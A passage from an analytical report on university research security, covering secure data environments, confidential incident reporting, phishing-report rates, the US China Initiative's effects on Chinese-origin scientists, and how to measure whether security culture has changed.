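Entering the code still takes some patience. Users at Irvine, nearly all of them students, found the system easy but annoying. Failed logins may explain some of the annoyance. At Irvine, 4.35% of attempts failed at the second step, as did more than 5% at the other two universities. Reynolds and colleagues found that people usually logged in within about a minute of a failure, but for a fifth of users the next successful login typically came hours or days later. Some of them may have had no reason to try again sooner. But a researcher who loses her phone on the evening of a deadline needs to log in right away, and will borrow a colleague's login unless the university has already given her a backup way to log in.

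Ten minutes a day is more typical of a login with several steps, such as starting a separate computer, connecting to a private network and entering a second password, then repeating them all after lunch because the session has expired. Sasse's slides describe someone who spent 30 minutes a day logging in. At that rate, the group of 40 would lose 4,400 hours a year, the working time of about three people.

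### Secure research environments and the way back to laptops

The group of 40 keeps its patient records in a secure research environment. A researcher typically connects from an ordinary laptop and sees the screen of a machine in the data centre. She can analyse the data there but cannot freely download them, and somebody may check her results before she can take them out of the environment.

Princeton University has run a secure environment for research data, Citadel, since 2019. In *Inside the Citadel*, Kopaliani describes it from its architect's viewpoint. The system has no connection to the internet. Its administrators can keep the machines running but can't see the research data, so a data agreement doesn't have to name them. Because of this restriction, researchers have to move their own data, which administrators used to help with.

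Researchers who were used to open clusters found Citadel's requirements cumbersome and resisted at first. They had to complete one to three hours of training, take a refresher every year and sign a set of rules. Kopaliani writes that the requirements proved valuable over time and reinforced a culture of accountability. She gives no figures, and researchers whose funders demand such an environment may have stopped objecting because they had no choice. Some practical problems were harder to get used to. Programs that check their licences online don't work in Citadel, and the system reached capacity three times before Princeton expanded it.

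Citadel operates with roughly half a full-time post, but that figure leaves out the hardware, the commercial security software at its core and the hours researchers spend moving data. Weill Cornell Medicine in New York has a larger team. Slides by Ben Maamar (2023) list two people each for infrastructure, security and operations, serving 312 users in 62 research groups. A vice-president who budgets for half a post should at least ask who will support users when that person is on holiday.

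Getting permission to use the data can take longer than any technical step. *ReLEAF* (2026), a proposal for faster access, cites a cross-European study in which researchers could expect to wait about six months for a permit and another six for the data, with wide variation. A postdoc on a two-year contract would spend half of it waiting. Under the proposal, custodians would admit researchers whose identity they know, without first examining their plans in detail, and would rely on algorithms and a review of what the researchers take out. This moves the effort to the point where data could leak, but a custodian who has promised patients a review of each project can't simply adopt the proposal.

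A secure facility that is slow to use can leave data more exposed than before. Suppose the five members who work on the hospital's scans move into a new environment where the queue for processors is four days long and adding a software library takes three weeks. One of the five has a conference deadline in nine days. She exports 2,000 scans as "results" and finishes the analysis on her own laptop, intending to delete them afterwards. The university now has an expensive secure copy of the scans and an unmonitored copy of 2,000 of them on her laptop.

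It takes only one such person. If each of the five has a 5% chance of making a private copy in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one copy is 23%. If frustration raises each person's chance to 30%, that figure rises to 83%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest why facility managers should track how long newcomers wait to run a first analysis, as well as how many attacks the facility blocks.

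A ban alone won't solve this. The University of California, Riverside, does not approve standalone office computers for highly sensitive data, according to *UCR Data Security Plans (DSP) and High-Compliance Research*. That rule is sensible for a university that offers something better, as Riverside does. Engineers can also block downloads altogether, which is reasonable for patient records. But Kirlappos and colleagues warn that rigid technical controls can turn people against the security team even when the controls prevent workarounds.

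Some inconvenient security measures are worth keeping. A check on large outgoing files may delay an honest researcher by a day, but it could catch somebody leaving with 90 gigabytes of data, as Yunhai Li did in Houston. Logging people out every 15 minutes while they read a long table annoys everyone and does much less to stop an insider like him.

### Somebody to ask

Many security questions have nothing to do with computers, and researchers often don't know which office deals with them. The University of Manchester's *New and improved Research Security Hub* (2026) announced a single website for these questions in January. The site covers visitors, travel, export controls and collaborations, and its flowcharts link directly to the responsible teams. The first two flowcharts are for doctoral students submitting a new project idea and for people who want to work while abroad, such as students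 going home for the holidays. These are good choices because they start with what the person is trying to do, so nobody needs to know the name of a regulation.

A website can direct a question to the right team, but the team still has to answer it. *Secure Research Environments Phase 1* (Armbruster, 2026) summarises a series of webinars by Internet2, an American technology consortium for universities. One speaker, Bill Barnett, said that university offices usually know how to work in pairs, but research cybersecurity needs three functions to work together, and nobody coordinates them. A university therefore needs to make one named person responsible for each question until somebody has answered it.

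The University of Iowa (2026) advises researchers to involve its compliance facilitation office early. A group that waits until the week it wants to send the data will see even a quick answer as an obstacle. The university also argues for secure environments and procedures that many projects can reuse. Without them, staff interpret similar requirements from scratch each time, often under a tight deadline.

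The shared due diligence repository that the Alan Turing Institute's team proposed would also save time. If 20 universities each spent six hours investigating the same foreign institute, they would spend 120 hours in all. If one university investigated and the other 19 each spent an hour considering their own project, the total would be 25 hours. But a mistake in the shared file would mislead all 20, so somebody has to date the entries, record the evidence and correct errors.

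At the National Academies' workshop, one participant asked whether an independent clearinghouse could provide research security services to groups of smaller universities. Geeta Krishna Swamy of Duke University pointed to a precedent in ethics review, where Duke and other institutions use a system run by Harvard.

British universities can also ask the government for advice. According to the UK Government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026) update, the team has 19 staff, 13 of them advisers based in five cities. Between March 2022 and March 2026 it worked with more than 155 institutions and recorded over 3,800 engagements, including more than 500 cases. Universities themselves raised most of the cases on which it gave tailored advice, which suggests that research offices find the team useful.

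Five hundred cases in four years is about ten a year for each adviser and roughly three per institution over the whole period. The team can therefore help with difficult collaborations but can't replace a university's own checks. It deals mainly with research offices, so a group leader benefits only if the office passes the question on. In the team's 2025 survey, institutions reported more confidence and more formal policies than in 2023, but the survey covered only institutions already in contact with the team. A confident office may also misjudge a partner.

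### Who pays

Canada's C$125 million research security scheme began in 2022, and after its first five years funding continues at C$25 million a year. In October 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced nearly C$25 million for 52 institutions, an average of about C$480,000 each. Moore, who lobbied for a British version on behalf of the Russell Group, wrote that some Canadian universities had hired staff to talk to academics about threats. The Russell Group estimated that a British fund on the same scale would cost about £25 million a year.

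A university qualifies for the Canadian fund's security money only if it receives at least C$2 million a year in eligible research funding, and its share grows with the amount above that threshold. The fund's general support for research costs goes to 156 institutions, three times as many as receive the security money. Universities must reapply every year and report on outcomes. This gives the government some control over the spending, but a university may hesitate to hire an analyst permanently on a one-year award.

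American universities mostly pay for research security themselves. The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research institutions, asked members what the federal disclosure rules alone would cost in their first year. COGR's *Research Security and the Cost of Compliance* (2022) gives an average of $444,008 for 22 mid-size and large institutions and $100,202 for four smaller ones. At these averages, disclosure would take 0.5% of a $20 million federal research budget but only 0.09% of a $500 million one. The figures call for caution because many were projections, four institutions are too few to represent the rest, and COGR wants the government to cover more of these costs. Still, it is plausible that small universities would spend a larger share of their budgets, since they too have to read every rule and set up a system.

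### Central staff, shared facilities and small universities

A university with money for support staff still has to decide whether to put them in departments or in a central team. Columbia University's *Secure Data Enclave* requires each project to have a qualified security officer, who can come from the researchers' own IT group or, for an annual fee, from the central research computing staff. Someone in the department is more likely to know what the group is doing and to notice an old shared password. Central staff see more cases, learn the rules thoroughly and can cover for each other. A large university probably needs a central team to run the secure environment and someone in each department with sensitive work to help people use it.

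If a group has to pay an annual fee for the secure server, it has a financial reason to use a laptop instead, which costs it nothing extra. Lori Ann Schultz told the National Academies' workshop that faculty at a previous institution accepted secure computing more readily when she presented it as an ordinary service, with instructions and a price. A clear price helps when a grant can cover it, but for unfunded work, such as a doctoral student's first project, the university would do better to pay the fee itself.

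It makes sense for a university with many sensitive projects to build its own facility, as Weill Cornell did. Others can rent or share one. UC Riverside's *UCR Secure Research Enclave* describes a cloud-based environment whose security the central IT team manages. Since 2021, Oak Ridge National Laboratory has let health projects with protected data use its supercomputers, under a framework called CITADEL that is unrelated to Princeton's. A shared facility spreads the cost of specialist staff, but its users have less say over the queue and the software, so they may be tempted to go back to their laptops.

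A small university can probably afford advice more easily than secure computing. If it starts 60 foreign partnerships a year and each check takes six hours, the checks take 360 hours, about a quarter of a post. Northeastern University, a larger institution, told the workshop that it has one and a half posts for research security compliance. The University of Missouri–Kansas City has been exploring whether it could use an outside vendor instead of hiring another full-time employee.

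Even simple equipment can require more support than a small IT department can provide. Schultz gave the example of lending a traveller a clean laptop. The laptop is safer because it holds no files, but the traveller needs her files to work, and somebody has to plan and maintain a secure connection so that she can reach them from abroad. Without that connection, she will probably email the files to herself before she leaves.

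If a small university has only one project with patient records, it could ask the hospital to let the researchers analyse them on the hospital's system. If the hospital can't do that, the university may have to turn the dataset down.

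## Reporting, fairness and the cost to collaboration

A researcher who emails unpublished files to herself before a trip and then loses her phone abroad may be the only person who knows that the files are at risk. If she rings the university that evening, an engineer can lock her account before anyone reads them. Waiting until she gets home would give whoever found the phone nine days to read them.

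Odd approaches also go unnoticed unless people mention them. Suppose a consultancy nobody has heard of offers a doctoral student £500 for a short report on her field, and makes the same offer to one student in each of two other departments. Each student thinks it is a lucky break, and only someone who hears about all three offers can spot the pattern.

People have understandable reasons to keep quiet, since mistakes are embarrassing and the university might punish whoever admits one. A student whose visa depends on her place at the university has far more to lose than a professor. Researchers with family or old colleagues in China are probably the most likely targets for Chinese intelligence services, and they have the most reason to fear that reporting an approach will bring suspicion on them. At the National Academies event in 2025, John Sarrao suggested thinking of international colleagues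 as targets of foreign interference rather than as threats. He wanted people to be able to raise security concerns without fear of reprisal, as they ideally can with laboratory safety.

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson of Harvard studied medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had recorded more. Her explanation was that nurses admitted their mistakes to approachable managers and hid them from harsh ones. Eight units are too few to settle much, but a university that punishes the first person to own up should expect others to hide their mistakes.

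### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken an ambiguous clearance as permission to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

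The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American pilots, set up a safety reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to an agency that could ground them, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can report it to NASA on a form with her name on a detachable strip. An analyst may ring her with questions before NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her and removes anything else in the report that could identify her. The FAA's rules bar it from using the report against her. If the FAA learns of the lapse another way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she can show that she reported within ten days. The lapse must have been unintentional,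 and she must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

The stamped strip gives a pilot some protection, so she has a reason to report even if she doesn't care about anyone else's safety. An anonymous form would hide her name just as well, but NASA could not call her and she could not prove that she had reported.

Nobody knows how many crashes the system has prevented. Reports are also useless if no one acts on them. After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found that existing data had already recorded thousands of close passes between helicopters and airliners at the same airport.

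Universities have no equivalent of NASA, which collects confidential safety reports from pilots but has no power to discipline them. The nearest equivalent would be an office shared by several universities, with no part in discipline, promotion or visas. It would have to protect identities more carefully than NASA does, because colleagues could recognize the only Iranian postdoc in a group of 40 even with the name removed, whereas a pilot is one of hundreds of thousands. The office might need to hold a case back until it could describe it alongside several similar ones.

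### How fast staff report scam emails

Scam email reports are the only security reports with good data. In the same 2021 trial where a training page failed to help, Lain and colleagues also studied a button that let more than 21,000 employees report suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within 5 minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

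Employees were right in 68% of their reports, or 79% if reporting ordinary spam counts as right. They did not tire of reporting over the 15 months, and those who received a message confirming a correct report went on to report more. In the last five months they reported emails from 252 real scam campaigns, which together included 28,830 emails to the company. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving about 1.5 a day for a person to examine.

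People whose jobs involved frequent computer use reported 22% of the fake emails, while those who used only one specialised program reported 7.6%. For the group of 40, a 10% reporting rate is a fairly cautious assumption. If each member independently has that chance of reporting an email, the chance of at least one report is 98.5%, the same as the chance that at least one member falls for an email that fools 10% of people. The group's size makes it easier for an attacker to get in, but also makes the group more likely to notice.

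The speed of reporting also matters. The table assumes that 10% of reports arrive within 5 minutes and 35% within 30, roughly as they did in the company. The first row is a guess at what might happen in a group where people expect blame or mockery.

| Chance that each member reports the email | At least one report within 5 minutes | Within 30 minutes | At any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 24% | 55% |
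| 10% | 33% | 76% | 98.5% |
| 22% | 59% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

These figures are probably too high, because the members wouldn't decide independently. Somebody may also type in a password before the first report arrives, but the report is still useful because an engineer can delete the email from the other inboxes and cancel passwords the thief hasn't used yet. The most valuable report comes from the victim, who knows which password to cancel. In the trial, only 6% of the people who fell for a fake email and saw no training page reported it straight away.

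Lain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people held back from reporting because they didn't know what happened to their reports or the IT department was slow to answer. Both problems are easy to fix. IT staff could send a two-line reply the same day, thanking the person for the report and explaining what the email was. This would probably encourage more reporting than another poster about phishing.

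### The China Initiative

Telling a university about a foreign post or an approach from a foreign official is more frightening than reporting a scam email, which rarely makes anyone suspect the person who reports it. Recent American history helps to explain this fear.

The US Department of Justice launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, theft of trade secrets and hacking. A growing share of the cases concerned academics accused of concealing Chinese posts or funding on official forms. According to Chu and Hirono (2025), two members of Congress who oppose the programme, the department never formally explained how it decided which cases belonged to the initiative and never published data on them.

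The best count therefore comes from journalists at *MIT Technology Review*, who by December 2021 had found 77 cases with 148 defendants, 88% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, but that figure understates the prosecutors' success because many cases were still pending and some of the alleged hackers were in China, where American courts could not try them.

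The best-known academic cases ended very differently from one another.

| Researcher | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Song Guo Zheng, Ohio State University | Hiding Chinese posts and funding while using NIH grants | Pleaded guilty to false statements; 37 months in prison |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Hiding a post in Beijing from NASA | The jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted him in 2021 |
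| Gang Chen, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Hiding ties to China from the Department of Energy | Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2022 |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard University | Lying about a Chinese talent programme and hiding income | Guilty on six counts; two days in jail and six months' home confinement |
| Feng Tao, University of Kansas | Hiding a post at a Chinese university | Guilty on four counts; a judge threw out three, and an appeal court the fourth in 2024 |

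Prosecutors did not charge any of the five with spying or theft. Zheng and Lieber had deceived their funders, and a university would want to know about conduct like theirs. The cases against Hu and Chen collapsed partly because it was far from clear that they had to disclose what prosecutors said they had hidden. A researcher who reads about those two cases may well conclude that an honest mistake on a form can lead to an arrest.

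The NIH's own investigations received less attention but ended more careers. According to Donovan, universities dismissed or parted with 119 scientists, almost half of those the agency investigated. A scientist who loses a job this way has no chance to be acquitted at trial, because an employer doesn't have to prove its case to a jury.

Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department official responsible for national security cases, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no sign that bias drove any decision, but that grouping cases under the initiative's label had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department treated people with ties to China differently. Prosecutions continued without the label. The FBI still had more than 2,000 cases related to China about two years later, according to Alabama Public Radio (2024), and Texas prosecutors charged Yunhai Li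 in 2025.

### Attempts to bring it back

Some members of Congress have tried repeatedly to revive the China Initiative. In September 2025 a House committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package and, in the accompanying report, told the Justice Department to restore the initiative, according to NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. Congress removed the instruction from the final version in January 2026. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) credits the removal to a campaign by more than 1,000 academics and other supporters.

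A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026), cleared committee in June and is still pending. It would create a six-year "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party. It calls for a strategy against "nontraditional collectors", people who gather sensitive technology for a foreign government without being intelligence professionals, and lists university researchers among them. The department would have to report every year on ten subjects, including the economic loss from Chinese theft. That estimate would be useful, but the list doesn't include how many cases prosecutors dropped or lost, which anyone would need to know to judge whether the old problem had returned.

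Some lawyers think the old approach is already back. Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, reports that Robert Fisher, a former prosecutor who later defended Gang Chen, sees a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had not led to charges. This is an informed impression rather than a count, since a defence lawyer mainly meets people whom investigators have approached.

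### Fear, departures and lost research

Yu Xie and colleagues published the most cited survey of scientists of Chinese origin at American universities, *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). About 1,300 of them, all in tenured or tenure-track jobs, answered it between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. The survey also found that 45% wanted to avoid applying for federal grants, yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

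The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the initiative, circulated the questionnaire, and frightened people were probably more likely to fill it in. The survey had no comparison group and took place at a tense time, just as Lieber's trial ended and prosecutors dropped the case against Chen.

A 2021 survey by Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona asked nearly 2,000 scientists at leading American research universities about government surveillance. About half of the scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about it, compared with 12% of the other scientists. Selective response could explain part of that gap, but hardly all of it.

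Fear may not change how people work, so their behaviour has to be measured too. In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Robert Flynn and colleagues used CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese researchers with others as tensions between the United States and China rose. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay in the country afterwards. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2% to 6%. For someone who writes five papers a year, that is 0.1 to 0.3 of a paper, a loss that is hard to notice in a single career but adds up across tens of thousands of scientists.

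Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) studied the NIH investigations more directly. They compared American life scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After 2018, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially in fields that depended heavily on NIH money and on Chinese collaboration. The comparison controls for anything that affected both groups equally, but it can't fully separate the effects of the investigations from those of trade disputes, visa restrictions and the pandemic, which disrupted work with China in particular.

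The work of researchers in China also suffered. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) found that after the China Initiative began, the quality of papers fell among Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. Most of this work was open science that Americans could also read and use, so they bore part of the loss, though some supporters of the initiative might count the decline as a success.

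The number of Chinese-born scientists leaving the United States each year rose from 900 in 2010 to over 2,600 in 2021, according to NextShark's *Trump's China Initiative could soon make a comeback*. The rise began eight years before the China Initiative. China was also building laboratories and offering good jobs, and there were more Chinese scientists in the United States who could leave. The investigations probably sped up the departures, but these totals don't show by how much.

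Evidence from outside the United States is more recent but much thinner. In *Science Europe Report on Research Security*, Famprikezi, Begum and colleagues (2025) summarise workshops at which European funders and research institutes described collaborations that had shrunk or stopped because of perceived risks or uncertainty about a partner. They warn that some researchers may avoid sensitive partnerships altogether while others ignore the risks, but the workshops produced no count of either group. The 2026 Manchester study, covered by Times Higher Education, also describes a chilling effect, but its survey records academics' views, not the number of projects they gave up.

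American researchers may soon face broader limits. *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026) describes a proposed White House rule that would restrict international collaboration and give political appointees control over research grants. The proposal drew nearly 500,000 public comments, and in August some lawmakers tried to put it on hold (Kovac, *U.S. lawmakers push to put controversial OMB research grant rules on hold*).

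### The case for the measures

Supporters of tough measures reply that people can count lost papers and departing scientists but not successful thefts, which leave no trace. A study that counts only the harm these measures do will always make them look unjustified.

The House committee that wanted to restore the China Initiative cited Justice Department figures. About 80% of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and around 60% of its trade secret cases had some connection to China. The figures give investigators good reason to pay attention to China, but they depend partly on where investigators chose to look, and most of the cases involved companies. They also can't show how likely a researcher of Chinese origin is to steal anything, because nearly all such researchers are never prosecuted.

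A better argument for the measures is that clear rules can make collaboration safer. A group leader who knows which partners are off limits can work with all the others without worrying. Famprikezi and colleagues want clear "red lines" for this reason, and they recommend managing risk rather than trying to eliminate it. Much of the fear among American scientists arose because prosecutors strictly interpreted rules that had been vague when the scientists filled in the forms. Better rules would have protected both the scientists and their funders.

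Sarrao said at the National Academies event that international work is part of what makes American science good, and that a country that gave it up would eventually have no research worth stealing. Donovan adds that scientists who stop talking to Chinese colleagues also stop learning what Chinese laboratories can do, which matters more in fields where China is ahead. He also warns that a researcher who is refused a grant still has the idea and can look for money elsewhere, possibly in the country that worried the officials; Lieber took up a post in Shenzhen in 2025.

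Neither critics nor defenders of research security measures have enough evidence to weigh the benefits against the harms. Critics have reasonable evidence that criminal investigations frightened people and modest evidence that they reduced research, but very little on the effects of milder measures such as checking a partner's funding. Defenders have real cases of theft and concealment, but no estimate of how many thefts the measures prevented. Donovan says that, outside classified settings, the shortage of public examples of harm makes it almost impossible to discuss seriously whether the measures work. Universities have to choose rules anyway, and it makes sense to prefer those that would do little damage if the threat turned out to be small.

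### Conduct and affiliations, not nationality

Nationality is a very poor way to find thieves, even if the risk differs greatly between groups. Some people argue that it is relevant because a state can put pressure on its citizens, for example through their relatives at home, and this does happen in some cases.

Suppose a university has 3,000 researchers, 300 of them from a country whose intelligence service is unusually active. If 1 in 500 of those 300 is stealing research, compared with 1 in 5,000 of everyone else, the expected number of thieves is 0.6 among the 300 and 0.54 among the other 2,700. A university that watched only the 300 would miss nearly half of the expected theft and treat about 299 innocent people as suspects. Those researchers would also report less to the university, although they are the people most likely to know about an approach from that intelligence service.

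Conduct is a better guide to risk than origin. Concealing a second job, copying far more data than a project needs, or refusing to say who pays for a partner's laboratory should prompt the same questions whoever does it. A filter based on origin would have missed Lieber, an American with no Chinese ancestry.

Affiliations matter too, because an institution can place obligations on its staff. Since 2024, Canada's federal research funders have refused grants for work that advances certain sensitive technologies if a researcher on the project is currently affiliated with, or funded by, any of about 100 named institutions. The list is public and past affiliations don't count, so researchers can check in an afternoon whether they have a disqualifying tie, and can fix the problem by ending it. But a hostile intelligence service can work through an institution that isn't on the list.

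Lists of restricted institutions also tend to grow. In October 2026 the chairman of a House committee on China asked the Defense Department to add 58 Chinese universities and 62 laboratories to its list of institutions subject to funding restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026). A longer list covers more people who merely studied a subject such as history at a large university. A fair check is based on what somebody did at the institution and how long ago.

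Other proposals ignore the distinction between affiliation and nationality. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that would withhold intelligence funding from the US national laboratories unless they deny entry to any foreign individual from a country of concern, such as China, Russia or Iran. The bill would exclude an Iranian physicist who had fled her government but not a European with a hidden contract in Tehran. Donovan objects to another bill, the SAFE Research Act, because it could force Americans out of an international project whenever a researcher from an adversary country joined, effectively giving China a veto over American participation.

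The law sometimes requires universities to consider nationality, as with British vetting of foreign researchers and American export licences. A university can still decline to add nationality tests of its own, and it can tell the people affected which law it is applying.

### Criteria, appeals and somebody safe to ask

Researchers need to know the criteria before they act. A published page could explain which ties they must declare, which usually lead to conditions, and which the university will refuse. Thieves could read the page too, so the university can leave out its detection methods, such as the size of download that triggers an alarm. Sarrao thought institutions could reasonably reach different decisions about similar risks, as long as those decisions were transparent.

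Even a good adviser will sometimes misread a partner's website or confuse two people with the same name. The researcher therefore needs written reasons for the decision and a way to appeal it to a panel of people who did not make it, at least one of whom understands the science. The panel also needs a deadline for ruling, perhaps ten working days, because a postdoc on a two-year contract who waits four months has effectively lost. Decisions that rely on secret intelligence are harder to review, but a panel member with security clearance could read the evidence and tell the others whether it supports the decision.

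The FAA's experience in 1975 is the best argument for separating advice from investigation. Few people will bring a half-formed worry to someone who might open a case against them. The adviser who helps researchers with partnerships should not also investigate misconduct, and neither her notes nor the questions people ask her should go into a disciplinary file. Crimes and serious danger have to be exceptions, and she should explain them before anyone starts talking. A university that can afford only one security officer could arrange for a neighbouring university to run its investigations, and run that university's in return.

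### An amnesty for late disclosure

When a university starts to take declarations seriously, many of its researchers will already have left something off old forms, usually an unpaid title or a small grant that they forgot or didn't think counted. Declaring it now means admitting that last year's form was wrong, but knowingly leaving it off again would be lying.

An amnesty removes most of the problem. The university could announce that for three months anyone may correct past declarations without punishment, on terms much like those that protect pilots. The protection would cover only unintentional omissions, and would exclude theft, fraud and anyone already under investigation. A few people will pass off deliberate omissions as accidents, but the university will at least learn about their foreign posts.

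The university must make clear that it can waive its own penalties but can't speak for a funder or a prosecutor. Someone whose error appears on an American federal grant application should talk to an independent lawyer before reporting it. In 2022 the White House issued guidance telling funding agencies to give researchers a way to correct disclosures. Coming forward voluntarily generally counts in a person's favour, but it does not give them immunity.

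Most people will wait to see what happens to the first colleagues who come forward. The university should therefore publish the results, without names, after the three months. If 30 people corrected their declarations, it might report that 26 only had to add a line to a form, 3 had to change an agreement, and 1 had to give up a post abroad.

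## Measuring whether the culture has changed

If an amnesty produces 30 corrected declarations, the university learns about 30 foreign ties but can't tell from them whether its culture has changed. Some people may have come forward because they trust the research office, and others because the announcement frightened them. The funders of the training, advisers and secure computing will want to know what these achieved.

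Nobody can currently say whether the research security culture in universities has changed. In May 2025 the National Academies held a two-day workshop in Washington, sponsored by the US Defense Department, on how to assess universities' research security efforts. In the closing session, Deanna Caputo of MITRE said that there are no passive data showing whether these efforts succeed. A university therefore can't rely on records it already keeps and has to collect new data.

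### What the workshop's speakers proposed

Several speakers already count the questions people bring them. According to the National Academies, Gregory Strouse of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, judges success by how many researchers come to him with a concern. Tam Dao counts how often faculty and administrators at Rice contact his office, and surveys the faculty. NSF counts inquiries from its own staff. Geeta Krishna Swamy of Duke said faculty report more, particularly about matters that wouldn't count as misconduct, when administrators deal with them in person.

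Another speaker, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University, asked for a balanced set of measures covering both a process's success and its negative effects. Participants suggested tracking how much research time compliance takes, whether foreign postdocs stay, and whether researchers stop applying for federal money.

Jason Owen-Smith of the University of Michigan proposed a more ambitious way to detect leaks. Laboratories sometimes make the same discovery at about the same time, and investigators could estimate how often this normally happens in a field. "Excess simultaneity", especially from places with no record in the subject, might then suggest that ideas are leaking. He would check the method against known cases, which is necessary because rivals also converge when a field becomes fashionable, and openly posted drafts spread ideas as effectively as theft would.

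The speakers disagreed about what success would be. Michael McQuade of Harvard thought that counting departures, collaborations and near misses mattered little unless the country also knew where it stood against its competitors. Christine Fox asked whether the national goal was to collaborate well or to start pulling away. A university can't settle that question, but it can set its own goal, such as keeping protected items protected while holding the number of sound foreign partnerships steady.

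The participants warned that thefts are hard to detect and that people may push a number up or down once they know somebody is collecting it. Kristin West of COGR objected to treating co-authorship and foreign funding as signs of bad behaviour, because they can equally be signs that American science is benefiting. She also warned that "gotcha" measures can have a chilling effect on research.

### How each measure can mislead

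The table sorts the likely measures by what they count.

| Kind | Measure | How it can mislead | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Courses completed | Approaches 100% when funders demand it, whatever people learned | Whether people can name the person to ask six months later |
| Behaviour | Questions to the research office | Rises when the rules become more confusing | The share that arrive before anyone signs |
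| Behaviour | Incidents reported | Rises with more trust or with more incidents | Incidents that the IT department found independently |
| Behaviour | Declarations corrected unprompted | Falls once people have cleared the backlog | How promptly people declare new posts |
| Outcome | Known thefts and breaches | Rises when detection improves | How long the university took to notice each one |
| Harm | Partnerships dropped | Includes some that people were right to drop | An independent adviser's view of a random sample |
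| Harm | Applicants lost | Depends on visas, pay and politics too | Similar departments without the programme |

Completion rates measure only compliance, but reports are harder to interpret. If staff reported 12 incidents last year and 24 this year, either incidents have doubled or people have become twice as willing to report them. Comparing these reports with a second list of incidents can show which. Suppose the IT department's own monitoring found 20 incidents last year, and staff had reported 6 of them. The reporting rate was then about 30%, which implies roughly 40 incidents in all. If monitoring finds 20 again this year and staff have reported 12 of them, the rate has risen to 60% and the total is still about 40, so people are reporting more. If monitoring finds 40 and staff have reported 12 of them, the rate is still 30% and the number of incidents has doubled.

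This works only if being on one list doesn't affect an incident's chance of being on the other. It also covers only incidents that could appear on both lists, such as a stolen login. The IT department's software won't detect a stranger offering a student £500 for a report.

Serious thefts are too rare to judge a programme by. A university that discovers one every ten years on average has a 61% chance of discovering none in any five-year period, even if it changes nothing. Five years without a discovered theft are therefore hardly any evidence that a programme is working.

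Harm can be just as hard to attribute. West cited a report in *The Economist* that applications from US researchers for jobs abroad had risen by 32%, while applications from abroad for jobs in the United States had fallen by 25%. Research security was only one of many possible causes in 2025. The National Academies record that Theresa Mayer of Carnegie Mellon University cautioned that some departures are a normal part of early careers. Harm may also appear late and in unexpected places. At the same workshop, Bhaven Sampat of Arizona State University described his research on American patent secrecy orders in the Second World War. The orders kept sensitive technologies out of view for a time, but firms moved their research into unrestricted subjects, and some effects on innovation lasted into the 1960s.

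A COGR survey found that the average projected cost of a research security programme could exceed $250,000 a year per institution, including new staff, infrastructure and opportunity costs. The survey also raised the question of which measures could show a return on that spending.

Rewarding any of these numbers would distort it, just as counting checks in promotion decisions would lead to needless checks. It is safer to use the counts to decide where to look more closely, and to keep them out of league tables.

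### What 98% of universities have in common

The British government's annual survey of cyber breaches shows how detection and exposure get mixed together. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from DSIT, Britain's former science department, 48 of the 49 universities that took part (98%) had identified a breach or attack in a year, compared with 43% of businesses.

Universities are probably more exposed than the average business, which may have only four employees, but they also look harder for cyber risks. All 49 universities surveyed had taken some action to identify them, compared with 52% of businesses. The survey counts only the attacks an organisation has noticed, and DSIT warns that the true figures may be higher. If one university suffers 200 attacks and notices 20, while another suffers 50 and notices 40, the second will appear to have suffered twice as many.

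The figure can't show improvement either. Phishing was by far the most common attack, and a single scam email is enough to count, so a university that cut its successful intrusions from 50 a year to none would probably still be among the 98%.

Comparisons between years have the same problem, and the samples are also small. The figure for the previous survey was 91% of 32 institutions, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson, and a change from 29 out of 32 to 48 out of 49 could easily be chance. The share of universities using or investing in threat intelligence also rose from 72% to 92%, which may have helped them find more attacks. The share testing their staff's awareness fell from 94% to 71%. DSIT gives a margin of error of up to 11.9 percentage points for universities and advises readers to treat such changes as indicative only.

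The survey's questions about consequences are more informative. Among colleges and universities that had identified a breach or attack, 49% suffered some harm to their systems, and 23% had accounts or systems used for illicit purposes. A single university could track the number of such misuses over time, though better detection would also raise that number.

### A survey, some interviews and a look at the files

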